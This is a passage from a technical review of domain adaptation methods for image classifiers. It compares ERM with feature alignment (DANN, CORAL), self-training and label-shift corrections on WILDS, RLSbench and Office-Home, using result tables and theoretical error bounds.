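| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | Loss | Tie |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | Probable loss | Probable loss |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | Loss | Loss |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | Tie | Tie |

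ERM has the highest average in every row, but chance could explain some of the differences. Camelyon17 results are the hardest to interpret because two runs of the same method often differ by ten points. With ten seeds, the most that Sagawa and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference from ERM would be about 3.7 points for DANN and 3.1 for CORAL. On that estimate, chance could explain CORAL's deficit of 4.1 points but is very unlikely to explain DANN's deficit of 13.6.

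On OGB-MolPCBA, results hardly vary between runs, so CORAL and DANN are both clearly worse than ERM, and DANN's average precision is more than a quarter lower. CORAL's 4.3-point drop on iWildCam is also clear. On PovertyMap, the results vary widely, but both gaps are large enough to exceed two standard errors even with only three runs, so they are probably real. On Amazon, the difference is about one standard deviation, and Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly.

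Some of these drops in performance also appeared on the source data, so they are not failures to adapt. On held-out images from the training cameras, CORAL scored 40.5 and ERM 47.0. On PovertyMap's source countries, the correlation was 0.54 for CORAL, 0.50 for DANN and 0.66 for ERM. The alignment loss seems to have removed information that these models needed in every domain. But on Camelyon17's source hospitals, CORAL nearly matched ERM, scoring 90.4% to ERM's 90.6%.

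Small batches may have contributed to CORAL's poor result on DomainNet, and its batches on iWildCam were even smaller. Each held 24 images, at least three quarters of them unlabelled, so CORAL had at most six labelled images from which to estimate the covariances of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. That would make the penalty mostly noise. But batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because CORAL also lost on OGB-MolPCBA, where a batch held 4,096 molecules, up to 1,024 of them labelled, and it tied on FMoW with at most 18 labelled images per batch.

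iWildCam has another problem for any method that matches distributions. Of the 819,120 unlabelled photographs, 108,452 show species that appear in neither the labelled training set nor the test set. An aligner that makes the two sets of features look alike has to put those animals somewhere among the species it knows.

### When the domain helps to predict the label

Gao and colleagues give a more general reason to expect feature alignment to perform poorly, which is that some features that differ between domains are useful for prediction. Wildlife cameras do not move, so photographs from one camera share a background. Some background details, such as the number of trees, do not help to identify animals at other cameras. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps to identify a blurred or half-hidden animal because, for example, African elephants do not live wild in Guatemalan forest.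 Similarly, hospitals differ in stain colour, which is unrelated to cancer, and in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which is associated with real differences in the tissue.

They analyse a linear model in which every domain has hidden attributes of two kinds. Robust attributes, like habitat, affect the label in all domains, and spurious attributes do not. Attributes vary between domains with variance $\tau^2$, and the model sees them with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, and let $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ be the true effect of the robust attributes on the label. Suppose that training randomizes every feature that depends on the domain. With unlimited examples per domain, the model's expected error on new domains then exceeds that of the best linear model by

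$$E_{\text{inv}}=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$$

The number of training domains does not appear in this formula. Collecting data from more cameras cannot help a model that has learned to ignore habitat. For ordinary training with $D$ domains and $p_{\text{dom}}$ domain-dependent features, where $D<p_{\text{dom}}$, the excess error satisfies

$$E_{\text{plain}}\;\ge\;\Bigl(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\Bigr)E_{\text{inv}}$$

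This lower bound falls as $D$ grows. If training randomizes only the spurious features, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$ once there are enough domains.

The theory is about augmentation in linear models, so it applies to DANN only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a domain classifier can use habitat to separate two sets of cameras, and training then pushes the featurizer to discard habitat information. Invariance is not always the worst choice, since randomizing everything did better than ordinary training in simulations with few domains and few examples.

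To separate the effect of habitat from that of the rest of the background, Gao and colleagues cut animals out of the iWildCam training photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Without augmentation, macro F1 on new cameras was 30.2. Pasting onto any background, which breaks the link between species and habitat, raised it by 4.5 points to 34.7. Pasting only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, which preserves that link, did better by 1.8 points, at 36.5. The result supports the claim that some domain information is worth keeping, but it also shows that invariance to the whole background can help on this dataset if the augmentation leaves the animal intact.

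An alignment loss can match the domains while mixing up the species. Gao and colleagues trained four domain-invariance methods (DANN, CDAN, CORAL and IRM) on the labelled source cameras, and most scored below the unaugmented model on new cameras.

### What did help

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 30.6 (1.1) |
| ERM | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) |
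| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) |
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| ERM with the hidden labels restored | – | 58.7 (1.4) | 44.0 (2.3) |

Augmentation raised ERM's average on all three datasets in this table, by 11 points on Camelyon17 and by one or two on the others. It made no difference on PovertyMap, whose satellite images have seven channels instead of three.

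SwAV's 91.4% on Camelyon17 is the study's best result for that dataset, and its runs varied much less than ERM's. Part of the advantage may come from pretraining itself. ERM started from random weights on Camelyon17, while SwAV first trained the same network on unlabelled patches from the target hospital, which took about three days on four GPUs. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing that hospital's patches from the benefit of seeing many tissue patches. On FMoW, where both methods started from ImageNet weights, SwAV's lead was only 1.5 points.

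Noisy Student gave the best FMoW result, 3 points above ERM. FixMatch had beaten every other method on DomainNet's sketches by more than ten points, but it fell below ERM on both Camelyon17 and FMoW. Its success on sketches, like that of DANN and CORAL, did not carry over. FixMatch updates its predicted labels in every batch from the start, which Sagawa and colleagues suggest might hurt generalization. Noisy Student first trains a model fully on the labelled data and then updates its predicted labels only once per round.

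For four datasets, the organizers had made the "unlabelled" examples by hiding existing labels. They restored these labels and trained ERM on all the data, as an informal upper limit on what self-training could achieve if all its predicted labels were correct. On FMoW, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%. Noisy Student achieved 3 points of that 24-point gain, and the alignment methods achieved none. On iWildCam, restoring the labels added almost 12 points, although the team also left out species missing from the labelled data and doubled the training time.

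On Amazon, training with labels for the target reviews added only 2.2 points, and training on ten times as many labelled reviews from other reviewers gave 54.7%, half a point above ERM. With so little to gain, a tie on Amazon is weak evidence against alignment. FMoW is a better test because labelled target images helped much more there.

### How far the result reaches

There are better objections to the poor scores than broken code. DANN beat ERM on DomainNet's sketches with the same implementation, so a bug is unlikely to explain at least DANN's poor scores.

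The study included only two alignment methods, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones such as CDAN, MCD and MDD can do better. They also pooled all source domains into one group and all unlabelled data into another, so DANN had no information about which camera or region an image came from. Aligning each region with itself over time might work better on FMoW. There is some evidence that newer methods may not help much. In *Make the U in UDA Matter*, Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023) reported trying several recent adaptation methods on WILDS and finding that they either performed worse than ERM or did not apply. However, they published no scores for these methods, and they were presenting a competing one.

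DANN and CORAL brought no improvement on any of the five datasets that supplied unlabelled target data. The sixth, iWildCam, had no unlabelled images from its test cameras, so it is fair to discount that result.

Model selection is a more serious problem, because a good score on the fourth hospital may not predict a good score on the fifth. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. In one Camelyon17 run from *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out source patches scored 69.5% at the target hospital. The checkpoint that best fitted predicted target labels scored 75.7%, and the one chosen with true target labels scored 86.1%. The choice of checkpoint therefore changed the score by almost 17 points,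 which is more than DANN's deficit on the same dataset.

DANN might therefore have done much better on Camelyon17 with oracle selection, which the team used on DomainNet, but ERM would probably have improved too. The WILDS rule is more realistic, though it still requires a labelled validation hospital, which many teams would not have.

Irie and colleagues found that minor changes to the training settings also raised the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. Ordinary training can therefore do better there than ERM's 34.8%.

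Finally, the backbones were small by current standards. Camelyon17 and FMoW used DenseNet-121, iWildCam used ResNet-50, and the text tasks used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These results therefore don't show whether alignment helps with a stronger backbone, though a stronger backbone alone could improve results a lot. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and it reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 without targeted augmentation or target images.

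### Later methods that beat ERM

By late 2023, ICON (invariant consistency learning), which Yue and colleagues introduced that year, led the WILDS leaderboard for methods that use unlabelled data. ICON has a second output layer that sorts the target images into clusters without using source labels. The classifier then learns to give similar predictions to two source images of the same class or two target images in the same cluster, and different predictions to pairs from different classes or clusters. A penalty on the variance between the source loss and the target loss prevents the classifier from fitting one domain at the expense of the other.

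ICON beat or tied ERM on all eight datasets. Its largest gains were on Camelyon17, from 82.0% to 93.8%, and on FMoW, from 34.8% to 39.9%. Much of the improvement came from existing methods that ICON incorporates. On Camelyon17 it started from the SwAV weights, which reached 91.4% on their own. On FMoW and iWildCam it included Noisy Student's self-training, which scored 37.8 and 32.1 on its own, compared with 39.9 and 34.5 for the full method. ICON's new parts added a little over 2 points on each of these three datasets.

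ICON relies on the target classes forming separate clusters. It is not feature alignment in the sense of DANN or CORAL, because no part of its loss pushes source and target features toward the same distribution. The cluster assumption makes little sense for PovertyMap, where the model predicts a number, or for OGB-MolPCBA, where the number of classes is unclear. ICON's scores on these two datasets, 0.49 and 28.3, equal those of ERM in the WILDS 2.0 study.

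*Okapi* (2022) comes closer to alignment. It pairs individual images from different domains, such as different camera locations, and trains the model to treat both images in a pair consistently. It drops images without a good enough match, so it does not force every unlabelled image to resemble something in the source. The paper reports improvements over ERM on WILDS 2.0 datasets. If they hold up, they suggest that selective matching avoids some of the harm of matching whole distributions.

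*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) compares DANN trained with augmentation to ERM trained without it on iWildCam. It lists DANN at 31.9, a score from the WILDS 2.0 study by Sagawa and colleagues, and ERM at 30.4, but ERM with the same augmentation had reached 32.2. On Camelyon17, the same table lists DANN at 64.5%, CORAL at 62.3% and ERM at 65.2%. It also credits the DANN and CORAL figures to the WILDS 2.0 study, but that study published 68.4% for DANN and 77.9% for CORAL. The figures in the table appear to come from Gao and colleagues, who used no target images.

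Qu and Xie's own method pretrains a network on unlabelled data, then fine-tunes it with augmentation designed for the specific shift. For Camelyon17, the augmentation varies the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes pathologists use to stain tissue. ERM reached 90.5% with the colour augmentation alone, compared with 91.4% for SwAV pretraining alone and 94.9% for the two together. A team that knows what differs between hospitals can therefore do almost as well without any unlabelled data as SwAV did with 600,030 target patches.

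Domain generalization methods, which see no target data, have also made progress. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) reports beating ERM on all four WILDS datasets it tested, by more than 10 points on Camelyon17. On FMoW, its method was the only one compared that had higher average accuracy than ERM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes MBDG, which learns from data how images change between domains and trains a classifier whose output stays the same under those changes. MBDG beat the best baselines on Camelyon17 by more than 20 points. It is an invariance method, but it compares each image with an altered copy of itself, so both have the same label.

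Gains of this size on Camelyon17 should be interpreted with care because the ERM baseline varies so much between studies. With the same DenseNet-121 network, ERM scored 82.0% in the WILDS 2.0 study, 65.2% in Qu and Xie's, and 63.9% in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026). A method that scored 84% would beat the lowest of these baselines by about 20 points and the highest by 2.

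The 2026 paper introduces CASA, which searches for the stain changes that most degrade the model's predictions and trains on them. CASA reached 93.9% with a network trained from scratch, while random changes of the same general kind reached 88.4%. AdvST, another adversarial method, altered contrast, sharpness and colour instead of stain and scored 56.4%, below ERM. Adversarial search helped only when the changes resembled the real difference between hospitals.

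The table shows the highest of these scores next to ERM's. A dash means that the paper did not report results on the dataset or used a different score.

| Method | Year | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, WILDS 2.0 study | 2021 | 82.0 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 2023 | 90.5 | 36.5 | – |
| ICON | 2023 | 93.8 | 34.5 | 39.9 |
| Connect Later | 2024 | 94.9 | 36.9 | – |
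| CASA | 2026 | 93.9 | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with targeted augmentation | 2023 | 97.1 | 45.5 | – |

On Camelyon17, the best results with the standard network have stayed between 93.8% and 94.9% since 2023. CASA's standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the ranking of the top three is unreliable. On FMoW, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports an improvement over ERM and IRM and attributes it to combining a frozen representation with several source classifiers. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation added about 6 points to a ResNet-50, and replacing that network with CLIP's larger one added another 9.

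## RLSbench: alignment when class frequencies change

Suppose half the patches from the training hospitals show tumour, but 90% of those from the new hospital do. If the source and target features have exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses them predicts "tumour" equally often in both domains. A classifier that makes no errors on the source predicts "tumour" for half the source patches, and therefore for half the target patches. Since 90% of the target patches show tumour, it gets at least 40% of all target patches wrong.

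Label shift is a change in how common each class is between source and target. RLSbench, a 2023 benchmark, tests how much label shift harms adaptation on 14 datasets. Many methods beat ERM when class frequencies match but do worse than ERM when the frequencies differ severely. A simple correction often recovers several points of accuracy, but label shift does not explain most of alignment's failures on WILDS.

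### Why matched features force errors

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the general two-class result. If $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the shares of one class in the source and target, perfect matching and zero source error imply a target error of at least $|\rho_S-\rho_T|$. A classifier that makes errors on the source has a little more room, because it can predict "tumour" more often than tumours occur there. With source error $\varepsilon_S$, the same counting gives

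$$\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|\rho_S-\rho_T|-\varepsilon_S$$

so a classifier with 5% source error still has at least 35% target error.

Real training only matches features approximately. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound that covers this case:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

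Here $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the label distributions, $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the feature distributions, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound assumes two classes, a fixed correct label for every input, one classifier for both domains, and label distributions at least as far apart as the feature distributions. It assumes nothing about how the images change.

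For the two hospitals, the bound only requires the sum of the two errors to be at least about 7%, so it is much looser than the counting argument. It is more useful for showing that bringing the features closer together raises the minimum total error when class frequencies differ. The bound is zero when class frequencies are equal, but alignment can still swap the classes.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of handwritten-digit and house-number datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. We would expect this pattern from the bound, though it could have other causes.

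In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) assume covariate shift instead, meaning that the probability of each label given an image is the same in both domains and only the mix of images changes. They argue that the source then only needs to cover the target, and that requiring the two distributions to be equal is too strict. For example, if the target contains only some of the source's digits, ERM's training data already covers the target, while alignment has to spread the target's digits over the features of all ten.

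Johansson and colleagues tested this by removing digits from the target one class at a time. When source and target images came from the same dataset, DANN got steadily worse. When the target digits had photographs as backgrounds, DANN helped at first but did no better than ERM once enough classes were removed. They then kept DANN's features and refitted only the classifier, using target labels. The refitted model did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. DANN's features could still separate the digits, so the problem was that DANN had placed target digits in regions the source classifier assigned to other digits.

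Wu and colleagues propose a looser form of alignment that limits how much denser the target features can be than the source features at any point. For the two hospitals, a limit of 1.8 times is enough to make zero error possible in both domains, but training may not find such a solution.

### How RLSbench works

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) combines eleven image datasets, two tabular datasets and one text dataset. The image datasets include VisDA, DomainNet, Office-Home, Camelyon17, FMoW and several variants of CIFAR and ImageNet. The tabular tasks are predicting income and hospital readmission, and the text dataset is CivilComments. The datasets give 56 source-target pairs. In some of these, the target is a held-out part of the source, so only class frequencies change.

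RLS stands for relaxed label shift. Under strict label shift, examples of each class have the same distribution in both domains. Relaxed label shift allows these distributions to differ by a limited amount. Garg and colleagues rely on the differences between existing domains rather than measuring this amount.

They leave the source unchanged, because a team can often choose its training data but not the data it will meet in use. They then resample the target to have new class frequencies $q$, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution:

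$$q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p_1,\dots,\alpha p_k)$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the original target frequencies and $\alpha$ is 10, 3, 1 or 0.5. Smaller values give more severe shifts. With ten equally common classes, two random target images have a 10% chance of sharing a class before resampling. On average, the chance rises to 18% at $\alpha=10$, 33% at 3, 55% at 1 and 70% at 0.5, where one class usually dominates. Two draws at each of the five levels, including the unchanged one, give 560 pairs.

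RLSbench compares ERM with 13 adaptation methods, including DANN, CDAN (labeled CDANN in the benchmark), MCD, FixMatch and Noisy Student. BN-adapt only replaces the means and variances in a trained ERM model's batch normalization layers with those of the target data. The benchmark's version of CORAL also adjusts a trained model, so it does not test Deep CORAL.

Garg and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight penalty that gave ERM the best accuracy on held-out source data, and used them for every method. They took other settings from the original papers. They also used held-out source data to decide when to stop training, and used target labels only for the final evaluation. This avoids oracle selection, but two important settings were tuned only for ERM. Using target labels to decide when to stop changed accuracy by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data.

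### Results as the shift becomes more severe

On images, the adaptation methods often beat ERM at the three mildest levels of class-frequency shift, where changing the frequencies made little difference. All of them got worse relative to ERM at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. At the most severe level, DANN, CDANN, FixMatch and BN-adapt dropped below ERM, but Noisy Student did not. The pattern was similar on tabular data. On text, DANN deteriorated in the same way, but CDANN was less sensitive to the shift.

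Garg and colleagues show these comparisons mostly as plots, but they also publish average accuracies over all five levels:

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | CDANN | FixMatch | BN-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| FMoW | 69.0 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| DomainNet | 50.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 50.7 |
| VisDA | 53.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 69.7 |

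All four methods beat ERM on average, because only two of the five shift levels are severe. The averages include held-out source data as one of the targets, so they are not comparable with scores from other studies.

On Camelyon17, DANN beat ERM by almost 10 points in RLSbench but lost by more than 13 in the WILDS 2.0 study. Both studies trained a DenseNet-121 from random weights with augmentation. They differed in tuning, in the rule for stopping training, and in which hospitals counted towards the score. One or more of these differences reversed the result.

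### The correction, step by step

Garg and colleagues combine two existing ideas into a correction that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Sample the labelled source data so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, predict a class for every unlabelled target example, then sample the target so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Train for one pass with the chosen method, such as DANN, on the two balanced samples, and return to step 2 until training ends.
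4. Estimate the true class frequencies in the target.
5. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's estimated frequency, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Balancing the classes in both domains removes the mismatch in class frequencies that makes errors unavoidable under alignment. The last step then adapts the classifier to the target domain's real class frequencies. If the balanced classifier gives a patch a 30% probability of tumour, and 90% of target patches show tumour, the adjusted probability is $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or 79%.

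Step 2 is the weak point because the predictions may be wrong. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 80% of the patches in each class at the new hospital. Most of the patches it labels normal are then tumours, and balancing by prediction only reduces the share of tumours from 90% to 83%. With 95% accuracy, the share falls to 66%. The correction therefore works best when the model is already fairly accurate, although repeating the step during training can help if the predictions improve.

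#### Estimating class frequencies

Simply counting predictions gives a biased estimate. The classifier with 80% accuracy would predict "tumour" for 74% of the target patches, when the true figure is 90%. RLLS (regularized learning under label shift), the estimator that Garg and colleagues use by default, corrects for known mistakes. It starts from the equation

$$Cw=\mu$$

where entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of source examples that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$, $\mu$ contains the shares of target predictions, and $w$ contains the ratios of target to source frequencies. For a balanced source, the equation becomes

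$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.74\\0.26\end{pmatrix}$$

and its solution is $w_1=1.8$ and $w_2=0.2$. Multiplying by the source frequencies of 50% gives the correct answer, 90% tumour and 10% normal. With real data, RLLS looks for the closest fit and adds a penalty that keeps the ratios near 1.

RLLS assumes that the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains. If the classifier detected only 60% of tumours at the new hospital but still recognized 80% of normal patches, it would predict "tumour" for 56% of patches, and RLLS would estimate a tumour frequency of 60%. A change in appearance can therefore look like a change in class frequencies.

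Adaptation can improve estimates of class frequencies by making the classifier's mistakes more similar across domains. Adapted models generally gave better estimates than ERM on images, but ERM's were often slightly better on text.

#### What the correction gains

The correction often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under severe shifts and changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no shift. On average across all shift levels and image datasets, it raised DANN from 70.9% to 71.8%, CDANN from 71.4% to 72.3%, FixMatch from 73.4% to 74.1% and BN-adapt from 69.7% to 70.9%. ERM, which received only the final re-weighting, stayed at about 69%. With the correction, these four adaptation methods beat ERM on images even when the shift was severe.

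No method was best everywhere. Corrected FixMatch did best overall on images, and corrected CDANN did best on tabular data. On CivilComments, re-weighting alone raised ERM from 86.8% to 89.1%, slightly above corrected DANN (88.8%) and corrected CDANN (88.9%). Alignment therefore added nothing there once ERM used the same information about class frequencies.

The correction sometimes reduced accuracy. On FMoW, it lowered DANN's accuracy from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDANN's from 60.8% to 55.2%. Balancing caused the drop, since re-weighting alone slightly improved both methods. With 62 classes, errors in the predicted labels may have made the balanced samples misleading.

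These scores are overall accuracies, so a classifier can score higher by favouring common classes. A team looking for a rare disease would need to check how re-weighting affects accuracy on that disease.

### Methods designed for label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, change the goal of alignment to matching the features of each class separately. If this succeeds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the source error on the worst class, whatever the class frequencies. Because the target has no labels, their methods IW-DANN and IW-CDANN estimate the frequency ratios $w$ during training and use them to weight the source examples given to the domain classifier.

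Their VisDA experiment isolates the effect of label shift by removing 70% of the source images from half of the classes and leaving the target unchanged. ERM's accuracy barely changed, from 48.4% to 49.0%, but DANN's fell from 61.9% to 52.9%. IW-DANN reached 60.2% with estimated class frequencies and 62.1% with the true ones, so correct weights recovered the whole loss. However, the reported scores are the best test accuracies during training, a form of oracle selection that hides any later decline.

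Results on RLSbench were less encouraging. IW-CDANN averaged 71.5% on images, above ERM but almost the same as CDANN without importance weights, and it often fell below ERM under severe shifts. Garg and colleagues suggest that weighting examples has little effect on large networks after many passes through the data, whereas resampling changes the mix of examples the network trains on.

SENTRY (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2020) makes several altered copies of each target image and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original. If most do, SENTRY trains the model to be more confident on that image, and otherwise to be less confident. It also balances the classes in both domains, as the RLSbench correction does. Prabhu and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on 27 of 31 shifts.

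In RLSbench, SENTRY averaged 66.1% on images, almost 3 points below ERM. It did well on Camelyon17 and VisDA but very badly on FMoW and on several ImageNet variants where training started from random weights. Garg and colleagues found its training unstable and attributed this to the step that reduces confidence. They skipped the initial ERM training used in the original method, which may have made the problem worse.

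A follow-up on Office-Home used SENTRY's original batch size. The source was product photographs:

| Target and method | Unchanged | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, FixMatch | 71.4 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Real photographs, SENTRY | 78.1 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 65.3 |
| Clip art, FixMatch | 41.5 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 39.4 |
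| Clip art, SENTRY | 45.8 | 46.5 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 27.3 |

SENTRY was better than FixMatch under mild shifts and much worse under severe ones. The results for the most severe shifts probably come from few test images. On held-out product photographs at $\alpha=1$, for instance, FixMatch scored exactly 100% and SENTRY 83.3%, as one would expect with a very small test set.

### How much label shift explains

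The VisDA experiment shows that label shift alone can remove most of DANN's advantage over ERM. Label shift is a weaker explanation for the results on WILDS, because Garg and colleagues describe the datasets in RLSbench, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, as having little or no label shift before resampling. DANN's large loss on Camelyon17 in the WILDS 2.0 study therefore needs another explanation.

On FMoW, too, DANN with re-weighting alone was still almost 9 points below re-weighted ERM, and the full correction widened the gap. The gap may also arise because adversarial alignment can distort useful features, as Jiao and colleagues note, and balancing the classes would not restore them.

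Label shift is more likely in wildlife camera data, because the mix of species varies from place to place. RLSbench does not include iWildCam, so we can't use it to determine how much of alignment's drop in performance on that dataset comes from changes in species frequencies.

FixMatch, which has no alignment loss, also fell below ERM under severe shifts, probably because a model that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. A poor result for DANN under label shift is therefore not enough reason to replace it with self-training.

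The benchmark's assumption that the examples within each class change only a little is also doubtful. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) questions it even for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later test set made to resemble the original, and uses controlled image alterations instead. VisDA's renderings and photographs differ far more than those two datasets do.

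### Missing classes and other recent work

The frequency ratio $w$ is undefined when a class appears in the target but not in the source. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) treats both this case and the opposite one, in which some source classes are missing from the target, as extreme label shift. It aims to classify the shared classes and put all new target classes into a single "unknown" group. A wildlife team that encounters new species needs such a method, because re-weighting known species cannot represent a new one.

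In *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) study the case where some source classes are missing from the target. They argue that weighting source examples can lead to over-fitting. They instead sample new labelled data to follow the estimated class frequencies of the target, and align features class by class. This agrees with RLSbench's finding that resampling worked better than weighting.

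When there are several source domains, some may also be unreliable. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows a fraction of them to be arbitrarily corrupted. In domain generalization, *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives the example of rare blood cells that are scarce at some hospitals. Its method encourages consistent predictions across hospitals and gives more weight to what distinguishes rare classes from the others.

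The same problem can arise when the output is a number. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) considers models that count objects in images, where one domain may contain more crowded scenes than another. Matching all the features would remove part of the signal needed for counting, so the method aligns regions of similar density without forcing the overall mix of densities to match.

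## What happens when the backbone is replaced by a stronger one

Most of the networks in the comparisons so far are ResNets or DenseNets, pretrained on ImageNet at best. A team starting now can download much larger networks pretrained on far more images, and ERM with such a network may already handle much of the shift. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and UDA-Bench (Kalluri and colleagues) both replaced the backbone and compared ERM with adaptation again.

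Their results clearly support the claim that a better backbone can raise target accuracy more than an adaptation loss does. They also show that adaptation usually gains fewer points over ERM on a better backbone, but the best adaptation methods still beat ERM on strong backbones when the shift was a change of style. On shifts from American to Asian scenes, adaptation almost always did worse than ERM, regardless of pretraining.

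### ERM with a large backbone

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a range of backbones on labelled photographs and tested them on the other styles in Office-Home, DomainNet and CUB (photographs and paintings of 200 bird species). On iWildCam, they trained on images from 243 cameras and tested on images from 48 others. Two of their larger backbones, ConvNeXt-XL (a convolutional network with 348 million parameters) and Swin-L (a vision transformer with 194 million), were pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has 14.1 million labelled images in about 22,000 classes. By comparison, the usual ResNet-50 has 23 million parameters and is pretrained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

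On DomainNet, ERM with ConvNeXt-XL averaged 45.3% over five target styles. The best published adaptation result in the comparison was 44.8%, from SImpAl with a ResNet-101. SImpAl used unlabelled target images and labelled images from five domains, while ConvNeXt-XL used labelled images from one. ConvNeXt-XL matched or beat SImpAl on every style except quick drawings, where it scored 11.4% and SImpAl scored 18.9%. On Office-Home, ConvNeXt-XL reached 83.5%, almost 11 points above the best adaptation result with a ResNet-50.

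Both the network's design and its pretraining data contributed to the higher accuracy. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with slightly fewer parameters and the same ImageNet-1K pretraining, raised average accuracy over ten targets from 45.6% to 49.5%. Pretraining ConvNeXt-B, a smaller ConvNeXt, on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K raised its accuracy on bird paintings from 45.4% to 65.2%.

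No backbone was best on every dataset. ALBEF, which was trained on images paired with text, reached 50.3% on DomainNet with ERM, 5 points above ConvNeXt-XL, but it performed badly on bird images.

Kim and colleagues compared large backbones without alignment to small backbones with it, so this is not a fair test of alignment. ImageNet-22K also supplies labelled images of many of the objects in the test, so some of the backbone's advantage comes from labelled data. But a team that can download the weights gets that advantage without labelling the images itself, and can reasonably try a better backbone before a more complicated loss.

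### A low baseline for ResNet-50

In the same comparison, ERM with a ResNet-50 averages 46.1% on Office-Home and DANN averages 63.9%. This is weak evidence of an 18-point gain from alignment, because the ERM average probably covers a different set of source-target pairs. Kim and colleagues copied both figures from earlier work, and the three target accuracies listed next to the 46.1% have a mean of 51.7%.

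Their own ResNet-50, trained with ERM, averaged 64.1% on the three targets. DANN's published result is no improvement on this baseline. CDAN's published 69.7% is 5.6 points higher, and the best result in the comparison, 72.8% from a clustering method called SRDC, is 8.7 points higher.

Most of the apparent 18-point gain came from the baseline, the same problem that appears when ERM is run in different codebases. DANN might still help on a ResNet-50, since it might also have done better with the newer training recipe.

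### Alignment on top of a large backbone

Kim and colleagues then added five adaptation methods to Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL. The table gives target accuracy for Swin-L first and ConvNeXt-XL second:

| Method | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 / 83.5 | 73.0 / 71.9 | 45.1 / 45.3 | 81.4 / 81.5 |
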